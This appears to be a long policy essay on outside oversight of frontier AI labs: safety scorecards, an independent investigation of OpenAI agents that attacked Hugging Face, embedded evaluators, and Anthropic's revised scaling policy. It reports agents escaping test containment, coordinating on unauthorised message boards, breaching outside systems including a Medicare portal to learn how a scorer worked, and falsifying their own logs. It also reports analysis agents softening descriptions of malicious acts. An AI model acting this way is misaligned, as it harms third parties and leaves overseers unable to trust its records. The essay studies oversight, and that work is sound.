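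In early August, OpenAI revealed two more problems in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference. Its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also lists a breach of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the attack. OpenAI says it learned only in August that its agents had got into the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June.

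Unlike OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, none of these cases is known to have been first revealed by an employee or journalist. But the companies didn't start disclosing them unprompted; ITPro describes a "wave of admissions" that began once the attack on Hugging Face was public. In September, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models and released the first six, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*.

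These cases can't be used to rank the companies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI spent months reviewing what its agents had done and notifying the affected organisations. A company that has announced no incidents may have contained its agents well or may never have searched its records.

### What the AI Safety Index missed

The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. Less than six weeks after that date, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

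The attack had not yet happened when the institute did its grading, and OpenAI says it did not learn of the Medicare access until two months after the evidence cutoff. Two of the other problems had already begun but were not public. Anthropic's models had been getting out of tests since April, and OpenAI's agents had been using the message boards since May. SaferAI's scorers and Stein-Perlman could not have found these problems either, because they also worked from what companies had published.

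OpenAI's lead was also modest, since its broader testing earned it only the same C+ as its two nearest rivals. The institute never claimed that this made OpenAI's models safe.

The choice of indicators is easier to criticise. The six for risk assessment cover tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, uplift experiments, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report faults. They measure how well a company finds out what its models can do, but none covers whether the test environment could contain a model that tried to escape. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill, and Anthropic's models also got out during hacking tests. A company that runs more of these tests gives its agents more chances to escape, so the breadth of testing that gave OpenAI its lead may have increased this risk.

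The institute had some reason to ask how companies contained their agents during tests. Its reviewers had considered an earlier incident at Alibaba Cloud that involved "agentic behaviors without permission", and credited the company with handling it properly. But they counted the incident under current harms, and it did not lead them to ask how other companies contained their agents.

The institute came closer on internal deployment. OpenAI had said in its survey answers that outside testing finished only after broad internal use, and the institute concluded that this period was "largely unassessed". Later evidence about the Hugging Face attack supports the institute's concern about models that outsiders never see. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research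 model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Testing shortly before a public release would not have covered that model.

This resembles the danger the institute described, because in both cases a powerful model ran inside the company without an independent check, though here the agents were taking a test rather than working for OpenAI's staff. Outside watchdogs had identified this area of safety practice as weak. SaferAI's median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and Stein-Perlman gave very low marks for preventing scheming. But the watchdogs had no evidence that anything had already gone wrong there.

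### What an insider could have known

An employee would not necessarily have known more than outsiders did. If OpenAI learned of the Medicare access only in August, its staff could hardly have warned anyone in June or July, unless somebody noticed it and the news never reached those in charge. The company presumably had records of what the agents did, but staff may not have read them. Transcripts of single agents from the Hugging Face incident often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), too long for anyone to come across one bad act by chance.

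The message boards are better evidence for the value of insider critics. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised, unauthorised boards since at least May. It is unclear when the researchers first noticed. If they knew in May or June, that information could have led the company to separate its agents more carefully before July. An insider critic who knew could have raised it with managers or taken it to the press, while an outsider had no means of discovering it.

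Insiders could also see a safeguard getting weaker before it failed. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies read or scan it for signs of misbehaviour. One of the institute's reviewers had independently made a general argument that this method was untrustworthy, but Korbak was in a position to know how well it worked on OpenAI's newest models. He published his account only after OpenAI had fired him, so it is not evidence that the company ignored a specific warning about Hugging Face.

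### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let a few outsiders examine internal records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to its offices on 29 July for two days. They returned for two more days on 5 August and again on 15 August, after telling OpenAI about gaps in the data.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Outside watchdogs who work from system cards have never had this kind of evidence.

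They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had made contact with one another and begun to cooperate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

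Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. This is a problem for future investigators because an agent's log is the main evidence of what it did.

The second and third visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, and the first made up about a fifth of the combined total.

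The investigators could then check for themselves how complete the evidence was. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Outsiders can use this kind of check to test whether a company has handed over the relevant records, instead of taking its word. But OpenAI could have ended the investigation after the first two days, which would have made the report much less reliable.

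### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the later compromise of its own systems. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions.

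The six-day investigation established a great deal about what the agents had done, but it did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned repairs would help. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would need answers to those questions. METR had proposed a fuller investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an investigation would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies dealt with the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

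The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down, and they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents.

These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. When the investigators asked another agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied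 to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is more than five times the yearly income the Midas Project reported in 2025. Even if a small watchdog obtained records on this scale, perhaps from a leak, it could not afford to analyse them the same way.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so they paraphrased others. They sensibly stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust them on that, but the investigators have reputations to protect.

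METR depends on good working relationships with the companies. The investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An outsider with no access to lose, such as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, doesn't face this pressure.

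An online commenter on *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" rather than the investigators for accepting them. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the powers of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and freedom to write what they like. The commenter suggested that if companies refuse, the law should compel them after serious incidents.

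Even on these terms, the investigation was well worth doing. Cotra, an AI risk researcher, called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Without the visits, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how its agents behaved.

### The promise of employee-level access

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the industry should slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these "embedded evaluators" as having access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents.

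An embedded evaluator could do much of what an insider critic can. Such an evaluator could have investigated the message boards in May, or read the discussions behind OpenAI's decision that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need extra safeguards.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but said that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

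On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. An evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier lab, do other significant business with one, or receive any reward that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition because, as Tom's Guide points out, it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture may still do good technical work, but a harsh verdict on Anthropic could damage a valuable business relationship, and readers would be right to remember that when Accenture reports favorable results.

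Nonprofits have conflicts of interest too. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although it uses computing credits the companies provide. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient with a company, but evaluators and lab employees still work in a small field where many people know one another.

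### The firings at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

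OpenAI disputed this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement that an investigation had found all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it remained committed to working with outside assessors. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

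The effect on other staff may not depend on who was right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He is in a dispute with the company, but if his account is accurate, it matters for evaluators as much as for journalists. The METR and Redwood investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had put the data together. An evaluator working in a company's offices will learn much less if employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly.

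### What OpenAI granted in November

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for weaknesses in the company's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help analyse them during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

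According to ITPro, the assessors may receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each study needs. This is far more access than any scorecard project has had. Apollo's four months on site is also much longer than the six days in the summer.

Even so, it is less than Altman promised. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property and can choose which employees Apollo's researchers may interview. Transluce may use only the models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee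 working on similar questions. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about the harsh headline, but these terms come from the companies' own announcements.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list.

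Under that rule, an assessor would have to involve the company before discussing an employee's concern in any depth. This defeats one of the main purposes of having assessors in the building, since a worried employee might want to tell them something precisely because managers would prefer to keep it quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

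Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge of 12 September. The company had linked the programme to the White House accord of 29 September, a weaker, voluntary agreement under which AI companies accepted independent assessment, and had not mentioned the pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the programme would be a first step, which is possible, since OpenAI calls it a pilot.

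### A finding that public evidence would have hidden

Longer access helped METR estimate the pace of AI development at Anthropic. The company gave METR internal data over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. In a report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR believed that much of the increase came from using AI to help develop AI.

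The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It also notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Outsiders who relied on public evidence could therefore have reached the wrong answer even with perfect analysis.

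Cotra, whose colleagues at METR wrote the report, compared its findings with Anthropic's commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would soon publish its own assessment of where it stood under the policy. In this case an outsider could test a threshold against internal measurements, which SaferAI's scorers and the Midas Project could not do.

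But readers can't fully check the result. METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is serious, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. An independent body with the right to read the full report could judge whether each redaction was necessary without making the details public.

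| Arrangement | What outsiders could see | Payment | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, over six days | No fee; about $400,000 in free computing credits | Dates, data supplied and redactions; agreement on the questions |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data over about eleven weeks, and staff interviews | No fee | Data supplied and redactions |
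| Accenture at Anthropic, announced in September | Access comparable to an employee's, as promised | Anthropic pays | Many details still unsettled |
| Four groups at OpenAI, announced in November | Selected models, data, documents and staff, differing by group | METR takes no fee | Scope of access and which staff outsiders may interview |

### Audits that a company cannot refuse

Every arrangement in the table exists because a company agreed to it. That will begin to change in Illinois in 2028, when the audit requirement in SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, takes effect. A company that expects a bad result won't be able to refuse an audit the law requires. It may still be able to influence the audit if it chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits. An auditor who checks a framework once a year could also miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where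 the important events took place within a week.

California's public registry of auditors makes it easier to find out who carries out audits, and conditions for joining could exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest. But being listed does not entitle an auditor to see a company's records.

Some proposals would also grade audits by level of access. At the lowest level, an auditor might have a short time to test a model and read selected documents. At the highest, the auditor would have continuing access to systems and staff, with enough independent evidence to detect deception by the company or its models. Such labels would stop companies from giving very different arrangements the same name. They would have been useful in November, when OpenAI called four agreements with different terms "embedded assessments".

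But a single scale could hide important differences. The investigators at OpenAI in the summer had little time but saw raw evidence that few outsiders see, while Accenture may have years inside Anthropic and a commercial reason to soften its criticism. A label would be more informative if it separately listed the depth of access, the source of funding and the right to publish.

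## Whether companies changed in response

Outside watchdogs rarely have the power to make a lab do anything, even where a law requires audits, so they rely on publicity. In theory, a poor grade embarrasses a company in front of people it needs. A researcher may take a job with a competitor, a business may choose another model, an investor may ask awkward questions, or a lawmaker may propose stricter rules. The company then improves to avoid further losses. This works only if those people notice the grade and act on it, and if the company expects a bad grade to hurt it more than making the improvement would.

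### What happened when an agency rated polluters

The best evidence that ratings can change companies comes from environmental research. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined how several hundred firms responded to ratings meant to guide investors towards socially responsible companies. It looked at firms that were newly rated because the agency widened its coverage, not because of anything they had done. Any later change in these firms was therefore more likely to be a response to the rating. A simple comparison of rated and unrated firms could mislead, because an agency may choose firms that are already changing.

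Firms with poor ratings improved more than other firms. They were especially likely to respond if they could improve cheaply or expected to gain more from it. For example, a firm that could cut pollution by replacing a leaking valve would have more reason to act than one that had to rebuild its factory.

Sharkey and Bromley tracked the toxic emissions of firms that KLD Research & Analytics, an early ESG ratings agency, began rating between 2001 and 2004, and of firms that remained unrated. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, firms responded to being rated whether the rating was good or bad. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's ratings from the early 1990s in which firms with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. The case for giving bad grades is therefore stronger than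 for giving good ones.

These studies covered far more companies than any AI scorecard does, and researchers could count pounds of toxic chemicals, whereas AI safety has no such measure. Still, AI companies have behaved roughly as the polluters did, making cheap changes, such as publishing a document, and resisting expensive ones, such as delaying a model.

### Improvements that cost little

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026, but the higher rank alone doesn't show that it responded to its bad grade. Meta would have reached fourth place even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI had all scored below 0.9 by July.

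Meta's own score is the better evidence of change. It rose to 1.32 after the company expanded its testing and framework. The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta with rewarding people who find faults that could lead to a catastrophe. Meta is not known to have said that the Index prompted any of these changes.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Only people who took part in those discussions could confirm this, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing that his project works. He also pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered the survey, compared with little or no interest at the start. However, the number that answered stayed at five between the last two editions, because Meta joined as xAI dropped out. Answering a survey takes little effort, so xAI's silence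 suggests that it saw little to gain from a better grade, though its reasons are unknown.

Whistleblowing policies are a more detailed test of whether companies changed. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit agreement. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, began a campaign for other labs to publish theirs. At the time, none of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral had done so. Anthropic was about to publish its policy in December, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI released a longer version of its own in January 2026.

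The nonprofit AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its old policy for raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI had expanded the policy from three pages to 13, given its compliance team a central role and created a separate category for AI safety concerns. It also promised to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But it still offered no appeal to employees who disagreed with the outcome, and it didn't make clear how independent the compliance team was.

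The campaign may not explain the overlap. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, and it mentioned no rating or campaign when it announced the new version (OpenAI, 2026). Both sides may have drawn on the same standards for good policies. AIWI's assessment is more credible because AIWI reported OpenAI's account itself.

One company, which the nonprofit has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute still counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published a whistleblowing policy.

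### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Pausing could set a lab back far more than publishing a policy would. According to one reviewer, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently, and Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

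Anthropic explained its change in the most detail. Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to train or release a dangerous model without the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that promise.

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons the same day. The company said the old policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed staff to develop better filters against biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and its ideas had influenced laws, including SB 53.

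Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. The thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Governments, meanwhile, had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety.

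A single company might also be unable to achieve some future safeguards. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible".

Its central argument is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

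### What the new policy requires

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but protection against theft by states has become a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic has also added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company must give its view of the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. These reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, so outsiders may learn about models they would never see in a system card.

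Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out situations in which the company will still delay a "highly capable" model. In AI research, this means a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
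| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic has close competitors and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

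The last row is not in Anthropic's own list, but it follows from the others. It describes the situation Anthropic fears most, which is also where the old promise would have mattered most.

An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The first condition may already apply if Ajeya Cotra was right in November 2026 that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research.

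### The critics' objections

In GovAI's analysis, two researchers argued that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced intense criticism for breaking the promise, and keeping it would have been a convincing warning to governments because pausing would have hurt the company. A report in which Anthropic called the risk too high but defended releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

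Another objection concerns trust. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, responded to this kind of criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that the promise was binding.

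Karnofsky is right about the later versions, but the history is less favourable to Anthropic. Its first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened this into the escape clause about competitors that SaferAI's scorers found. The clause was in a footnote, and GovAI's researchers say Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was firm. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said a company would delay a model "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

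Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the risk reports and public goals but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed limit, a company can accept a little more risk each time and never reach a point where it has to stop. Engadget also noted that the change came during a Pentagon pressure campaign, but Anthropic didn't give that as a reason, and the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

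GovAI's researchers became more positive about the policy as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old promise gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards. On balance, they thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

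That is a good argument for openness, but openness doesn't replace the old promise, which outsiders could have compared with Anthropic's conduct. Under the new policy, they depend more on the company's own account of how dangerous its models are and how well it is meeting the goals it chose.

Anthropic's overall score in the Index gave it little reason to reconsider. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute advised it to restore the promise. But its score fell only from 2.67 before the rewrite to 2.66 after it, and it stayed in first place. Other improvements may have offset the retreat's effect on the score.

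Anthropic has acknowledged a smaller outside influence on its policy. On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) said it had clarified two passages because readers had found them unclear. One defined the AI research threshold that Cotra used in November 2026. A clearer definition helps anyone who checks the company's conduct, but Anthropic said neither change significantly altered the policy.

By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a slowdown or pause under certain conditions, but none had offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, they wanted several leading companies, including some in both the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

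### Separating publicity from the law

SB 53 could explain many of the improvements even if watchdogs had no effect. California's governor signed it in September 2025 and it took effect in January 2026, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI linked its policy to the law and to the attorney general's page for whistleblowers. Companies that sell AI models in Europe also had to prepare for the EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because they worried about their trade secrets.

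OpenAI first published its policy almost a year before the governor signed SB 53, and the exit agreement scandal is a much likelier cause than the law. The whistleblowing duties that AIWI lists under SB 53 include anonymous reporting, regular updates to the person who raised a concern, and annual notices to staff. A company could meet all of these without publishing its policy. The law may therefore explain better protections, but companies may have published them more because of reputation, recruitment or competition between labs.

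Researchers could use the Index to test whether laws led companies to improve. The institute has matched many of its indicators to provisions in SB 53, the EU Code and other laws. If companies improved only on the indicators that the laws cover, the laws would be the more likely cause. Similar improvement on the other indicators would suggest that publicity or some other pressure also contributed. Researchers would need to compare the underlying evidence rather than the grades, because the reviewers give a single grade for each domain and may become stricter over time.

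Another test would be to follow companies after they enter the Index, much as Chatterji and Toffel did with environmental ratings. Mistral joined in July 2026, so researchers could compare its later conduct with that of similar ungraded companies. A single company would prove little, but the evidence would improve as the institute added more. The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies. Emails or meeting notes could show whether managers discussed a bad grade before changing a policy, and current and former employees could say whether anyone cared.

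### Who uses the ratings

The Future of Life Institute lists The New York Times, the Financial Times, Nature and Reuters among the outlets that covered the Winter 2025 edition of its ratings. Most readers probably saw little beyond the letter grades, so the institute's rounding matters more than it should.

There is less evidence that investors or lawmakers act on the grades. The institute says policymakers rely on the Index but doesn't name any. The clearest political reactions have been to specific lapses, which give legislators more to act on than a grade does. For example, sixty British politicians complained about Google DeepMind's late safety report. It is also unclear whether staff from the watchdog projects have served as expert witnesses. They could help a court understand what a safety framework requires, even without knowing what happened inside the company.

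The watchdogs use one another's work. AIWI checked the claims in OpenAI's old whistleblowing policy against data from the Index, then discussed its findings with the company's leaders. The grades may therefore influence companies more through specialists who meet with them than through public embarrassment, although that influence is harder to see.

### Better grades without better safety

A company can raise its grade by writing better documents without changing its practices. The institute publishes advice for each company on how to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice, such as the suggestion that xAI build a substantial safety team, would be hard to follow without real change. But a company could publish a whistleblowing policy in a week and still ignore the people who use it.

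KLD's environmental ratings, which recorded both "strengths" and "concerns", had a similar weakness. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that firms with more concerns had slightly more pollution and violations in later years, but that strengths did not accurately predict either. If AI companies are similar, a record of incidents and broken promises may predict their future conduct better than the policies for which they earn credit.

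Companies can also protect their reputation by promising less. If a lab makes ten promises and breaks two, a check of its record would show that it kept 80% of them. If it had withdrawn those two in advance, it would have kept 100% without doing anything differently. SaferAI's scorers would notice the missing promises but not the broken ones, so a reader needs both kinds of check to tell whether a lab is keeping more of its promises or just making fewer.

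A related problem is that companies can set themselves goals that are easy to meet and hard for outsiders to check. Less than six weeks after publishing its roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects, as a company should if it takes such goals seriously. But launching a project is much easier than making a model harder to steal, and outsiders can't inspect the projects or read the internal report.
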